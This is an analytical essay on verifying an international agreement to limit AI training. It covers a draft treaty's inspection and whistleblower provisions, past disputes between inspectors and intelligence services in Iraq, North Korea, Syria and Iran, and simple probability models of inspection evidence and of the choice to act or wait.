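Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) present a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants the world to halt superintelligence development until it can be made safe. Their treaty would set the 10^24 FLOP limit discussed earlier and require monitoring of training runs above 10^22 FLOP. The United States and China would at first be the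 only members of its Executive Council. A Coalition Technical Body would coordinate inspections and track chips.

Under the draft, the technical body would leave spying to governments, an approach Baker and colleagues also favour. A special division would collect tips from member states and whistleblowers. The United States and China would also each run an independent verification effort based on their existing intelligence services, so the draft adds inspection to national intelligence without trying to replace it.

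The technical body would have to give both powers everything it receives or produces, unfiltered. This would reassure each power that the inspectorate was not keeping secrets for the other, but it would also discourage tips. If American intelligence reported a hidden data centre in China, the Chinese government would be entitled to see the report. Scher and colleagues want the division to protect its sources, and they cite a common rule among intelligence services that nobody may pass on shared information without the originator's permission. That rule conflicts with the duty to share everything, so negotiators would have to write an exception. Without one, the United States would probably submit only what it could safely reveal, such as a satellite image.

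Credible information could lead to a challenge inspection. The host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours of the council's decision. Until they arrived, officials from another member state could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year.

The Executive Council would have to approve a challenge inspection unanimously, so the United States and China could each block one on its own territory. By contrast, under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues used as a model, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council's members vote to stop it. In the AI draft, the inspected country would also have to approve the inspectors. The draft gives the two powers this much control because no agreement could work without them. Challenge inspections would therefore be most useful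 when Washington and Beijing both suspected a third country. When they suspected each other, the only evidence either had might be its own intelligence and the other's veto of an inspection.

The draft also forbids member states to interfere with each other's national technical means or to use deliberate concealment that impedes them. Earlier treaties between Washington and Moscow had similar clauses, but this draft counts cyber operations among the protected means. A government can leave a rival's satellite alone without much harm to its own security. But if a rival's hackers are reading an AI developer's messages, it is unclear whether fixing the security flaw would count as interference. The clause covers only activities consistent with international law, and governments disagree about how that law applies to hacking. If fixing the flaw were forbidden, the developer's models would be exposed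 to criminals and other countries too, and few governments would accept that.

### Inspectors who might steal

The host government also has reason to worry that inspectors might steal model weights or algorithms, or help somebody sabotage the chips. Baker expects such fears to be one of the main sources of opposition to AI inspections. The draft treaty could add to the fears because it gathers chips in declared places, partly so that other countries can disable the chips if their owner breaks the agreement.

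Under the draft, a developer planning a monitored training run would have to show the technical body all its code and data. The body's staff would read them under supervision, either on site or through an approved secure system, with a log of who had looked at what. American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre would then have to approve the run in writing, and they could not take away any data or storage devices. But the technical body could ask for copies of the model, including the finished version, and would have to share what it received with the American and Chinese governments, which, read literally, would entitle them to a French company's model, for example.

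The developer might not lose many secret methods this way. The draft allows only techniques on an approved list for training runs of this size, so a law-abiding developer would have few new methods to steal. The most valuable targets would probably be larger models trained before the agreement and still running in monitored data centres. Military and intelligence sites could have less intrusive checks, but other countries might think this unfair or worry that the sites could be used to hide something.

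Baker and colleagues would prefer to have jointly vetted machines, rather than people, examine the sensitive material. It would then be important to limit how much information could leave. A slow connection can protect a model's weights much better than it can protect ideas. At 1,000 bits a second, copying a two-terabyte model would take about 500 years, but sending a one-page description of a new training method, roughly 25,000 bits, would take 25 seconds. An inspector could also simply remember the description.

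Baker believes that, with privacy-preserving inspection methods, the remaining risk would be similar to the risks that states accepted in nuclear arms control. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. The comparison is limited because a thief who copies a model's weights has the model, while learning a missile's location did not give an inspector the missile.

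### Whistleblowers

An employee who knows about a secret training run could report it to the inspectorate or to a foreign intelligence service. The service may be better at protecting its sources, but the employee's government will probably call a report to it espionage. A report to the inspectorate looks less like treason and may be more convincing to other countries.

The draft treaty would let people report anonymously to the technical body or to any member state. It would cancel non-disclosure agreements that prevented them from reporting, forbid retaliation against them and their families, and offer them asylum and safe travel. Scher and colleagues note that the nuclear treaties give informants no such protection, but they find precedents for asylum in American law. A 1949 act let the United States admit up to 100 defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 act offered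 up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union and the Baltic states.

But asylum helps only people who can leave their country, and a government with a secret AI project can take away its engineers' passports. The draft makes mistreating a whistleblower a violation, but the Executive Council would have to rule on it, and the American or Chinese government could veto a ruling against itself. The technical body would also have to protect the whistleblower's identity while giving both governments all its information. Under the draft, an American or Chinese engineer who reported a state project could not be sure which duty would prevail.

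An inspection can expose a whistleblower even if nobody leaks the name. Richter and Kusner (2026), in *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, point out that European rules require confidential reporting channels but guarantee nothing about what an organisation can infer from a visit soon after a report. Suppose inspectors have a 2% chance of visiting a particular data centre in an ordinary month and a 90% chance after a report. If the operator thought there was a 5% chance that somebody had reported it that month, a visit would raise that to 70%. If only a few people knew the secret, the operator could start questioning them.

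Richter and Kusner would address this by adding some randomness to the choice of sites. They set a limit, δ, on how much one report can change the probability of any pattern of inspections. If δ is 0.1, a report can raise the chance of a visit that month from 2% to at most 12%. A visit would then raise the operator's suspicion from 5% to at most 24%.

The simplest method is to ignore the reports most of the time and pick a site at random. Richter and Kusner prove that this wastes nearly all the information. With 100 sites and δ at 0.1, inspectors would choose the site with the most reports at most 11% of the time, however many reports there were. Richter and Kusner instead propose adding random noise to a running count of reports for each site and inspecting the site with the highest total. Inspectors would then usually visit a site that had many more reports than any other.

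This would suit a large company with many worried employees better than a small secret project. A lone whistleblower is protected only because the inspectors will probably not act on the report, and five reports together could raise the chance of a visit to at most 52%. The guarantee also covers only what an organisation can learn from the pattern of inspections, so it doesn't protect an informant from a government that looks for them in other ways, such as tapping phones.

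## When inspectors and intelligence services disagree

Inspectors sometimes follow a tip, find nothing, and report back to a government that still believes the tip. The best-documented dispute of this kind was over Iraq. In late 2002 the American and British governments were sure that Saddam Hussein had chemical and biological weapons. UN inspectors searched for nearly four months and found almost nothing. The two governments invaded in March 2003 anyway, and their own search team later concluded that Iraq had destroyed its stocks more than a decade earlier.

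### What American intelligence claimed

American intelligence agencies had been fairly cautious at the start of 2002. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2004), they agreed that war and inspections had destroyed most of Iraq's banned weapons capacity. They had no direct evidence that any chemical or biological weapons remained, although they thought some might.

By October they were much more definite. *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002) gives the main findings of their joint assessment, a National Intelligence Estimate. In it, they judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was making more. They put the chemical stockpile at 100 to 500 tonnes and believed that Iraq had mobile factories for biological agents. They also judged that Iraq would probably have a nuclear weapon by the end of the decade if nobody stopped it.

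The agencies admitted having little specific information about the chemical stockpile and many other parts of the programmes. They blamed Iraqi concealment, and one of the judgements they graded for confidence was that they were not detecting some of what Iraq was doing. This suspicion was reasonable, because Iraq had hidden a great deal before 1991, but it also meant that a lack of evidence would hardly count against the estimate.

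The nuclear part relied heavily on evidence that inspectors could check. Iraq had tried to buy large numbers of high-strength aluminium tubes, and most agencies thought it wanted them for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. A foreign intelligence service had also reported that Niger planned to sell Iraq perhaps as much as 500 tons of yellowcake, a partly processed form of uranium.

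Some American analysts doubted both claims. Technical experts at the Department of Energy thought the tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges. The State Department's intelligence bureau considered artillery rockets a far more likely use, partly because Iraq had made so little effort to keep the purchases secret. The bureau also called the reports about African uranium "highly dubious". The inspectors would therefore be settling an argument among analysts as well as testing the official view.

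### Nearly a thousand inspections

Inspectors returned to Iraq on 27 November 2002, four years after the previous inspectors left. The IAEA looked for nuclear work. The United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), which had replaced UNSCOM, looked for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Shortly before the war, Squassoni (2003) told Congress in *Iraq* that few people in Washington expected much from the inspectors.

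UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, and the IAEA carried out 237 inspections at 148 sites, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*. Earlier inspectors had visited about four-fifths of these sites, so anyone who thought Iraq had moved its weapons somewhere new could still think so afterwards. Access was not a serious problem. Iraq let the IAEA into every facility it asked to see, including presidential compounds and private homes, according to the IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003).

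The IAEA investigated the tubes by reconstructing how Iraq had come to order them, using rocket designs, purchase records and committee minutes that Iraq handed over. Critics had wondered why ordinary rockets needed such precisely made tubes. The documents showed that Iraqi engineers had set the original tolerances before 1987 by measuring a few imported rockets, and that several committees had changed them later as the project struggled. In *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, an address to the Security Council on 7 March 2003, IAEA head Mohamed ElBaradei said that Iraq had probably not wanted the tubes for centrifuges and that it was highly unlikely Iraq could have redesigned them for that use.

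At the same meeting, ElBaradei told the Council that the Niger documents were not authentic. His staff had compared them with genuine letters from Niger's government. The IAEA later wrote that a forged contract did not prove that Iraq had never tried to import uranium.

UNMOVIC had a harder task because a biological weapons factory can be small. American intelligence on the mobile factories depended largely on an Iraqi defector codenamed Curveball. He had described a site where vehicles could slip in and out past a temporary wall. Inspectors visited on 9 February 2003 and found that the wall was permanent, according to an American commission's report quoted in an article archived by Global Policy Forum. Blix (2003) told the Council in *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC* that inspectors had found mobile food-testing laboratories and containers of seed-processing equipment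 elsewhere, and that they had looked for underground factories with ground-penetrating radar and found none of those either.

The inspectors found some violations. A panel of experts calculated that Iraq's Al Samoud 2 missile could fly further than the permitted 150 kilometres, and UNMOVIC supervised the destruction of 72 of these missiles. Inspectors also found 14 empty rocket warheads designed for chemical weapons and 231 illegal missile engines, although Iraq had declared importing only 131 engines. These finds are some evidence that the inspectors could catch Iraq breaking the rules, but Iraq had declared the Al Samoud 2 missiles itself.

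Interviews with scientists were less useful. UNMOVIC asked for 54 private interviews and got 14, and Blix warned that fear of the regime cast doubt on anything Iraqis said. He also told the Council he would rather have twice as much good information about sites than twice as many inspectors.

He estimated that the remaining work would take months. The IAEA thought it could give credible assurance about nuclear weapons in two to three months. The UN withdrew its inspectors on 18 March, and the invasion began the next day.

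### What was there

American and British forces began with a list of 147 top-priority sites and about 400 others, and had started investigating 19 of the 147 by the end of April, according to the Iraq Inquiry (2016), a British public inquiry chaired by Sir John Chilcot. The British foreign secretary, Jack Straw, was already doubtful. "Knowing it was there is not the same as knowing it is there," he wrote to Prime Minister Tony Blair.

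The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team of more than a thousand people, took over the search and published its main report in September 2004. It had much more freedom than the UN inspectors, and it answered most of the questions despite having less evidence. Officials of the old government had burned documents, and looters had stripped many sites while soldiers searched for weapons rather than records.

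| American claim in October 2002 | What inspectors had found by March 2003 | What the Iraq Survey Group concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Aluminium tubes were for centrifuges | Probably for rockets | Best explained by rockets |
| Niger planned to sell Iraq uranium | Documents not authentic | No evidence that Iraq sought foreign uranium after 1991 |
| Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme | No sign of it, but the review was unfinished | Programme ended in 1991, with no concerted effort to restart it |
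| Iraq probably had 100–500 tonnes of chemical agents | No significant stocks, but some old weapons still unaccounted for | Iraq had destroyed its undeclared stockpile in 1991 |
| Iraq had mobile biological factories | None found | No evidence that they existed |
| Iraq's missiles exceeded the 150 km limit | True of the Al Samoud 2 | Iraq had been developing missiles beyond the limit |

The group also thought that Saddam wanted to rebuild some of these capabilities once UN sanctions ended. The inspectors could have learned little about this, because intentions leave no evidence at a site.

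The inspectors did best on the narrowest claims, such as whether a tube fit a centrifuge or needed redesigning, and whether a letter matched the ministry's other letters. They were much less able to say that a country the size of California had no anthrax anywhere.

### Why clean inspections changed few minds

Officials in Washington and London could read the inspectors' reports without changing their views because the reports covered two different questions. One was whether the inspectors had found banned weapons, and the other was whether Iraq had accounted for all the weapons it once had, which it had not. Two headlines about the same final report were therefore both fair. In June 2003 the UN titled its press release *UN Inspectors Found No Evidence of Prohibited Weapons Programmes* (2003), and the American government's news service covered the report in Aita (2003), *Blix Says U.N. Weapons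 Inspections "Produced Little" Prior to War*.

British analysts extrapolated much of their assessment from the missing items, according to War on the Rocks. But Iraq had kept poor records of what it destroyed, or said it destroyed, in 1991, so gaps in its accounts would be expected even if the weapons no longer existed. Blix (2003), in *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council*, warned against assuming that an item existed merely because it was unaccounted for.

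Analysts also gave too much weight to Iraq's past behaviour. The Iraq Inquiry found that British officials never considered whether Saddam had changed his position when he faced an invasion, and that they treated his denials as more evidence of deception. Iraq would have denied having weapons whether or not it had them, so the denials should have made almost no difference to their assessment.

A prediction that came true misled the British in a similar way. In November 2002 they received intelligence that Iraq's coming weapons declaration would leave out its banned programmes and overwhelm the UN with paperwork. The declaration was enormous and described no current programmes. But a country that had no banned programmes, and had been ordered to account for everything it had ever done, might have produced much the same document.

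Stinson (2004), in *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, reports that a British review led by Lord Butler found "serious flaws" in the intelligence. Butler was surprised that nobody had re-examined the quality of the intelligence in early 2003, as the inspectors kept finding so little. The Joint Intelligence Committee, which wrote Britain's main assessments, looked at Iraq's declaration in December 2002 and did not return to it before the war. The Iraq Inquiry's *Iraq WMD assessments, October 2002 to March 2003* concludes that Blix's report of 7 March should certainly have prompted a review.

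Tim Dowse, who then headed the Foreign Office's non-proliferation department, told the inquiry that new reports of Iraqi concealment had arrived every few days. Each would have looked weak under proper analysis, he said, but together they convinced him that more vigorous inspections would find something. Even together, such reports provide very little evidence if analysts already expect concealment and interpret every lorry movement as an example of it.

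The American commission led by Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman found in 2005 that analysts had assumed Saddam was still pursuing the weapons when they interpreted what little evidence they had, according to RFE/RL (2005). The Iraq Inquiry quotes the commission's conclusion that the American agencies were "dead wrong in almost all" of their pre-war judgements about the weapons.

In February 2003 the agencies could have told their governments that they were less sure Saddam had chemical weapons than they had been in October, without concluding that the weapons were gone. The WMD Commission (also known as the Robb-Silberman commission) reported an argument in their defence, that nobody could have concluded Saddam had no chemical weapons when he had used them, lied about them and obstructed inspectors. This is a good defence against the charge that the agencies should have known the truth.

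### How far a clean visit should move belief

Some simple probability shows how much less sure. Suppose a government thinks there is a 70% chance that a country is violating an agreement. Each visit has a 60% chance of exposing a real violation, the visits are independent, and innocent countries always pass. After one clean visit, the probability of a violation is

(0.7 × 0.4) ÷ (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3) = 0.28 ÷ 0.58, or about 48%.

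A second clean visit lowers it to 27% and a third to 13%.

Now suppose that 30% of violators would keep the forbidden work somewhere inspectors can never visit. Each visit still has a 60% chance of catching any other violator. At the start, the government gave a 21% chance (0.7 × 0.3) to a violation out of inspectors' reach and a 30% chance to innocence. Clean visits cannot distinguish between these two cases, so however many follow, the government's belief that there is a violation cannot fall below 0.21 ÷ 0.51, or about 41%.

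| Clean visits | All violators within reach | 30% out of reach | 90% out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| One | 48% | 58% | 69% |
| Two | 27% | 49% | 68% |
| Three | 13% | 45% | 68% |
| Any number | Close to 0% | Never below 41% | Never below 68% |

The last column looks a lot like official opinion about Iraq. An analyst who believed that Saddam had hidden nearly everything beyond the inspectors' reach could watch hundreds of visits find nothing and stay almost as confident as before. The arithmetic would be correct, but the conclusion would depend entirely on the 90% figure, which visits cannot test because it concerns places they don't reach.

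In disputes over undeclared sites, the two sides often disagree about whether most violators or only a few could stay out of inspectors' reach, and each new visit leaves them about as far apart as before. The two sides need evidence about the places nobody visits, such as a count of missing chips or a list of what the country has bought, because better inspections of known buildings won't help.

In this example, a clean visit can never raise the probability of guilt. An official can say "they must be hiding it better than we thought" to explain why their belief in guilt has fallen only a little, but not to justify a stronger belief. An official who is just as confident after three clean visits must think the visits had no chance of finding anything, which would be odd if their own government had supplied the addresses.

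Visits to those addresses also test the sources who supplied the tips. Suppose a service sends inspectors to ten sites and says that each tip has a 70% chance of being right. If the tips are that good and a visit has a 60% chance of exposing a real violation, each visit should come back clean 58% of the time, and all ten should come back clean about 0.4% of the time. Suppose the government started out 90% sure that the sources were this good, and the only alternative was that they were worthless. After ten clean visits, it should be about 4% sure.

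This is roughly what Butler thought officials had missed. UNMOVIC couldn't search all of Iraq, but when Curveball's supposedly temporary wall turned out to be permanent, all his other claims about mobile factories became less believable, including those about places the inspectors had never seen.

The model treats visits as independent, but they are not really independent if inspectors return to the same building with the same instruments. The 60% would also be a guess unless somebody had tested the inspectors against hidden equipment. Iraq is only one case, too, and it offers an example of each error. Before 1991, inspectors there had reported nothing wrong while a large nuclear programme went on around them.

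### An empty tunnel in North Korea

In 1998 American officials suspected that North Korea was building a secret underground nuclear facility at Kumchang-ri, about 40 kilometres from its nuclear centre at Yongbyon. Newspapers reported the suspicion in August. Quinones, a former State Department desk officer for North Korea, argued in *North Korea's Underground Construction* that members of the intelligence community had leaked it to influence policy. He pointed out that North Korea put all sorts of things underground and urged the US government to ask for an inspection before drawing conclusions.

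North Korea at first refused to admit Americans on acceptable terms, then asked for $300 million. In March 1999 the two governments agreed on a visit, and the United States promised to help North Korea grow potatoes. The Arms Control Association reported that the United States also continued to provide large amounts of food, which Washington insisted was purely humanitarian. NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility* reports that North Korea received 600,000 tons of food after the inspection, worth about $300 million. It is hard to say how much of that food was given in exchange for the visit, but its value was close to what North Korea had originally asked for.

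Fourteen American specialists spent three days at the site in May and found a large complex of empty tunnels, mostly bare rock. A State Department spokesman, James Rubin, said that construction had not reached the stage at which any nuclear equipment would be there, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Reassured on Suspect Site as Perry Visits North Korea* (1999), so the lack of equipment was weak evidence of the site's purpose. The shape of the tunnels was much stronger evidence. FAS reported that the team judged them unsuitable for a reactor that makes plutonium and poorly designed for a plant to extract it. A second team visited a year later and found nothing changed, according to the Washington File's *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000).

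The visits took several months of negotiation and perhaps some food, and they removed a suspicion that had threatened an important nuclear agreement. As critics pointed out, they could not guarantee what North Korea would do with the tunnels later. They also could not show that it had no secret nuclear work elsewhere. In 2002 the United States accused it of trying to enrich uranium, and in 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists an enrichment plant at Yongbyon.

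The inspectors at Kumchang-ri and in Iraq were right about what they saw. The wider suspicion turned out to be wrong in Iraq and partly right in North Korea, but finding nothing suspicious at one site could not have shown anyone which case they were in.

### What a visit to a data centre could refute

An intelligence service might claim that a particular building is training a forbidden AI model, or that a secret AI project exists somewhere in the country. An inspection could come close to refuting the first claim but could only weaken the second.

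If inspectors see every room of the warehouse that supposedly held 5,000 AI chips and find furniture, the claim is almost certainly false. The owner could have moved the chips first, but that many fill about 625 servers, which together weigh around 80 tonnes, and somebody watching the road would probably notice. The building would also provide evidence, as the tunnels did at Kumchang-ri. The servers would have needed about 7 megawatts of power and enough cooling to match. A warehouse with an ordinary electricity supply could not have run them, but an empty hall with 7 megawatts of cooling would be a reason for further suspicion.

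It is harder to settle whether the chips are training a model, because an operator can stop a training run in seconds and switch to innocent work. Suppose the intelligence service is 70% sure that training is happening, and a surprise visit would have a 90% chance of catching it. A clean result lowers the probability of training to about 19%. If a day's warning cuts the chance of catching it to 45%, the same result lowers the probability only to 56%. Inspectors could partly make up for the warning by checking logs or saved copies of the model, provided these were hard to fake.

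A clean visit to a suspected warehouse is weaker evidence against a secret project than against the claim that the warehouse houses it. Suppose the service is 70% sure that a project exists and thinks that, if it does, there is an even chance it is in the warehouse. Even a perfect inspection that clears the warehouse leaves a 54% chance that the project exists elsewhere (0.35 ÷ 0.65). The figure should fall further if the tip about the warehouse was the main reason to suspect a project. If the service was only 20% sure before the tip arrived, and the tip has proved worthless, its estimate should return to about 20%.

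Inspectors can still weaken a claim about a whole programme by looking at what the programme would need. In Iraq, the IAEA got closer to a general answer than UNMOVIC, mainly because making a nuclear weapon takes more industry than making a batch of anthrax. The IAEA found that Iraqi factories had decayed, the known uranium was still under seal, and less than a third of the old centrifuge staff still worked for the successor company. A large AI project needs chips, power and engineers, and inspectors could ask similar questions about those.

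An accusation is easier to check if the accuser states the size of the project. If a country is accused of secretly training a model on at least 100,000 H100-equivalents, chip counts and electricity records could cast serious doubt on the claim. Almost no inspection could refute a vaguer accusation that the country is "doing something secret with AI", partly because that is probably true of every large country.

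### What each side should commit to beforehand

In May 2003, when the search teams were finding nothing, Americans in the Gulf asked a British defence official whether the public would accept the war if Saddam turned out to have had only the expertise to build weapons. He thought not, and that the governments would need at least hard evidence of a programme Iraq could have restarted quickly and of efforts to conceal it. This was a sensible question to discuss, but they should have discussed it before anyone started looking for weapons.

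Before an AI inspection, the intelligence service could write down what it expects the inspectors to find, how sure it is, and how sure it would still be if they found nothing. The prediction has to be one that would probably be false at an innocent site. "The operator will be slow to hand over its logs" is a poor prediction, since a company protecting trade secrets would be slow too. "The third floor contains at least 4,000 chips" is much better. The service should also say how likely a violator would be to operate beyond the inspectors' reach, and why, because it will be tempted to raise that figure afterwards.

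The inspectorate should also state how likely it was to detect a violation. "We found no evidence of a violation" could mean that inspectors searched thoroughly or that they could never have found one. It would be more useful to say that their methods have a 95% chance of finding 5,000 chips in a building of this kind, a 40% chance of finding 100, and almost no chance of detecting a training run that ended last month. Those figures would need to come from trials against people trying to evade the inspectors.

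The accused government could say in advance what the building is for and which records will confirm this. Iraq's explanation of the tubes became convincing because it came with designs, invoices and committee minutes that the IAEA could check against one another.

An intelligence service may fear that a precise prediction will expose its source. It could put the prediction in a sealed envelope and leave it with a third country that both sides tolerate, to be opened after the inspectors' visit. This would not protect the source completely, since the accused government would eventually read the prediction and learn what the service had known. If that is too dangerous, the service could seal only its probabilities. Other countries could then at least see whether its confidence had changed.

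## Acting on disputed intelligence or waiting for inspectors

A government that suspects a rival of secretly training a forbidden AI model could bomb the data centre or sabotage it with malware. It could also ask for an inspection and hope that the inspectors arrive before the training run ends. Between these extremes, it might ask the operator to pause the run, or to switch off the chips while observers watch the power meter. It might also impose sanctions, or prepare an attack without launching it. The best choice depends on how likely the violation is and how much time remains, and the government usually has to guess at both.

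### A simple model of the choice

Let p be the probability that the violation is real, C the loss from acting against an innocent party, and L the loss if a real violation succeeds. If the government waits, there is a probability h that the training run finishes before inspectors get in. If inspectors get in first, they have a probability s of finding a real violation. Assume for now that inspectors never raise a false alarm, that acting always stops a real violation, and that the government can stop any violation the inspectors find.

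Acting is then a mistake only if the suspect is innocent, so its expected cost is

(1 − p)C.

Waiting is a mistake only if the suspect is guilty and either the run finishes first or the inspectors miss it, so its expected cost is

p[h + (1 − h)(1 − s)]L.

If p = 0.5, C = 4, L = 10 and s = 0.7, with C and L in arbitrary units, acting has an expected loss of 2. Waiting has an expected loss of 1.5 if the run cannot finish before the inspectors do, and 5 if it certainly will. This government should therefore wait only if h, the chance that the run finishes first, is below about 0.14, or one in seven.

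| Change to the example | Waiting is cheaper when h is below |
|---|---|
| None | 0.14 |
| Violation less likely (p = 0.3) | 0.90 |
| Violation more likely (p = 0.7) | Never cheaper |
| Wrongful action costs twice as much (C = 8) | 0.71 |
| Missed violation costs twice as much (L = 20) | Never cheaper |
| Better inspectors (s = 0.9) | 0.33 |
| Worse inspectors (s = 0.5) | Never cheaper |

Whether a government should act or wait depends heavily on p, the probability it assigns to a violation. If it thinks a violation is 30% likely, it should nearly always wait, and if it thinks one is 70% likely, it should act at once. In 2003, American and British officials' estimates about Iraq's weapons were wrong by more than this 40-point difference.

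The claim that waiting is never better than acting immediately slightly understates the case for waiting, because the model assumes that the government gives up after a clean inspection. If the government could still act then, and the training run could not finish in the meantime, waiting would be no worse than acting immediately. To justify acting before an inspection, a government therefore needs reason to think that time is short as well as that the suspect is guilty.

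The model also leaves out several costs of acting. An attack may fail or only delay the project, and the suspect may retaliate whether or not it is guilty. Suppose an attack stops only 60% of real violations, which adds 2 to the cost of acting in the first example, and retaliation adds another 1. Acting then costs 5. Waiting costs at most 5, even if the run is certain to finish first, so acting is no longer better than waiting.

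The model also leaves out the possibility that a country will shut inspectors out for years after an attack, which would lower s in every later dispute. But it makes waiting look better than it is by assuming that somebody will stop whatever the inspectors find. In 1993 the IAEA had good evidence against North Korea and still could not get into the suspected waste stores.

### The reactor at al-Kibar

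In the spring of 2007 Israel showed the American government photographs from inside a large building at al-Kibar, near the Euphrates in eastern Syria. The photographs showed a reactor under construction that closely resembled the one in which North Korea made its plutonium. Syria had not declared the reactor to the IAEA, and Israel wanted the United States to bomb it.

American analysts agreed with Israel that the building contained a reactor but were less sure that it belonged to a weapons programme. Officials told reporters in April 2008 that the analysts had high confidence in the first judgement and low confidence in the second. Their confidence was low because they lacked direct evidence, such as a plant for extracting plutonium or work on a bomb. They did not consider a weapons programme unlikely, and could think of no other good explanation, since the building had no power lines to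 carry electricity away and was a poor design for research.

In his memoir *Decision Points* (2010), George W. Bush recalls telling the Israeli prime minister, Ehud Olmert, that he could not justify attacking Syria's reactor unless US intelligence agencies would say it was part of a weapons programme. Bush preferred to expose the reactor and demand that Syria give it up, backed by the threat of force. Olmert disagreed, and Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor on 6 September 2007.

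The two governments disagreed more about the deadline than about the evidence. Syria was probably years from a bomb, because it would have had to run the reactor for a long time and then extract the plutonium. Measured against that deadline, h was close to zero. But Israel was worried about the reactor starting up, which could have been only weeks or months away. Bombing it after that might have spread radioactive material along the Euphrates, so Israel expected to lose its best option long before Syria had a weapon.

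Inspectors visiting in the summer of 2007 would probably have confirmed the reactor within a day, but the Americans were already confident about that. They would have learned much less about Syria's plans. The main value of a visit would have been to convince other countries and give them a chance to stop the project without bombing it.

Syria did not retaliate, which counts in favour of acting. Israel stayed silent about the attack, which probably made it easier for Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, to do nothing. But the attack made it much harder to establish what the building had been. Syria cleared the ruins and put up a new building there. The United States did not brief the IAEA until April 2008, and inspectors reached the site that June. They found particles of processed uranium, which Syria blamed on Israeli missiles. Syria refused to let them back, and the IAEA took until May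 2011 to conclude that the building was "very likely" a reactor.

### Iran in June 2025

On 13 June 2025 Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities, and the United States joined on 22 June. Iran's case is more complicated than Syria's because inspectors were already in the country, and in the two weeks before the attack the IAEA had published findings that either side could quote.

The International Atomic Energy Agency had spent years investigating four sites Iran had never declared. On 31 May it reported that three had belonged to a secret nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s, and that some of the work had used undeclared nuclear material. It found no credible sign that such a programme was still active, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern*.

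On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. In its resolution (IAEA, 2025), the board regretted that Iran had not given technically credible explanations for undeclared material, and noted the agency's concern about Iran's growing stock of highly enriched uranium. The board did not find that Iran was building a bomb. A few days later, IAEA head Rafael Grossi said the agency had no proof of a systematic effort to build one (*IAEA Chief Says There's 'No Proof' Iran Working Toward a Nuclear Bomb*). He could not say whether there was clandestine work that the agency didn't know about.

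The Israeli and American assessments went further, in opposite directions. Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu said that intelligence shared with the United States clearly showed a secret plan to turn the uranium into weapons, according to Michigan Public (2025). Lillis and Cohen (2025) reported in *Israel says Iran was racing toward a bomb* that American agencies had concluded Iran was not actively pursuing a weapon. According to CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement*, both governments worked from shared intelligence, which included signs of explosives experiments and of nuclear scientists gathering in groups. An explosives test might be part of a bomb project or might only keep the option open, so the same report could support either view.

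Estimates of how soon Iran could have a nuclear weapon ranged from about a week to three years. Michael Kurilla, the American general responsible for the Middle East, testified that Iran could make enough weapons-grade uranium for a simple weapon in about a week if it decided to, according to CBS News. American intelligence put the time to build a bomb at three to six months, according to a Reuters report relayed by JNS (2026). The people who spoke to Lillis and Cohen said Iran was up to three years from being able to build a weapon and deliver it to a target. These estimates don't contradict one another, because they cover different stages of developing a weapon, but politicians can quote whichever one supports their case for acting or waiting.

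Two governments could also agree on p and h and still choose differently. Suppose both think a violation is only 10% likely, with C = 4 and s = 0.7 as before. A government that sets L at 10 should wait whatever the value of h, because its expected loss is at most 1 from waiting and 3.6 from acting. If L is 50, acting has the lower expected loss once h is above 0.6. A small country within range of the weapon might well set L much higher than a large one far away. Some of the disagreement between Israel and the United States may have come from a difference in L, which inspectors couldn't have settled.

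The bombing also prevented an inspection that could have given both governments useful information. On 12 June, Iran notified the IAEA of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that it had never shown to inspectors. They were due to visit the plant on 13 June, the day the attack began, according to *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile* (Weiss, 2026).

### What inspectors lost

Shortly after the fighting ended, the IAEA said its inspectors had verified Iran's most highly enriched uranium a few days before the attack. By the end of June 2025 the agency had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety. In July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. Iran and the agency agreed on new inspection procedures in Cairo in September, but Iran cancelled the agreement on 20 November, after the IAEA's board passed another resolution.

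As a result of the attacks, the IAEA could not say a year later how much of Iran's uranium enriched up to 60% remained or where it was (*Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, 4 June 2026). It also could not say whether Iran had stopped enriching uranium or how many centrifuges it had. The agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of this uranium when the attacks began, containing about 265 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235. The IAEA's rule of thumb is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for one bomb, so the stock would be enough for about ten bombs after further enrichment.

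Some of this ignorance predates the attacks. Iran had kept inspectors out of its centrifuge workshops since February 2021, when it also stopped applying the Additional Protocol. But it still allowed nearly daily inspections at its declared facilities until June 2025, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*.

Satellite images were a poor replacement for inspections. They showed the IAEA that vehicles regularly visited the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored enriched uranium, but the agency could not tell what the vehicles carried. In February 2026 it asked to see inside the tunnels, and Iran replied that they had come under illegal attack. The agency still doesn't know exactly where the Isfahan enrichment plant is.

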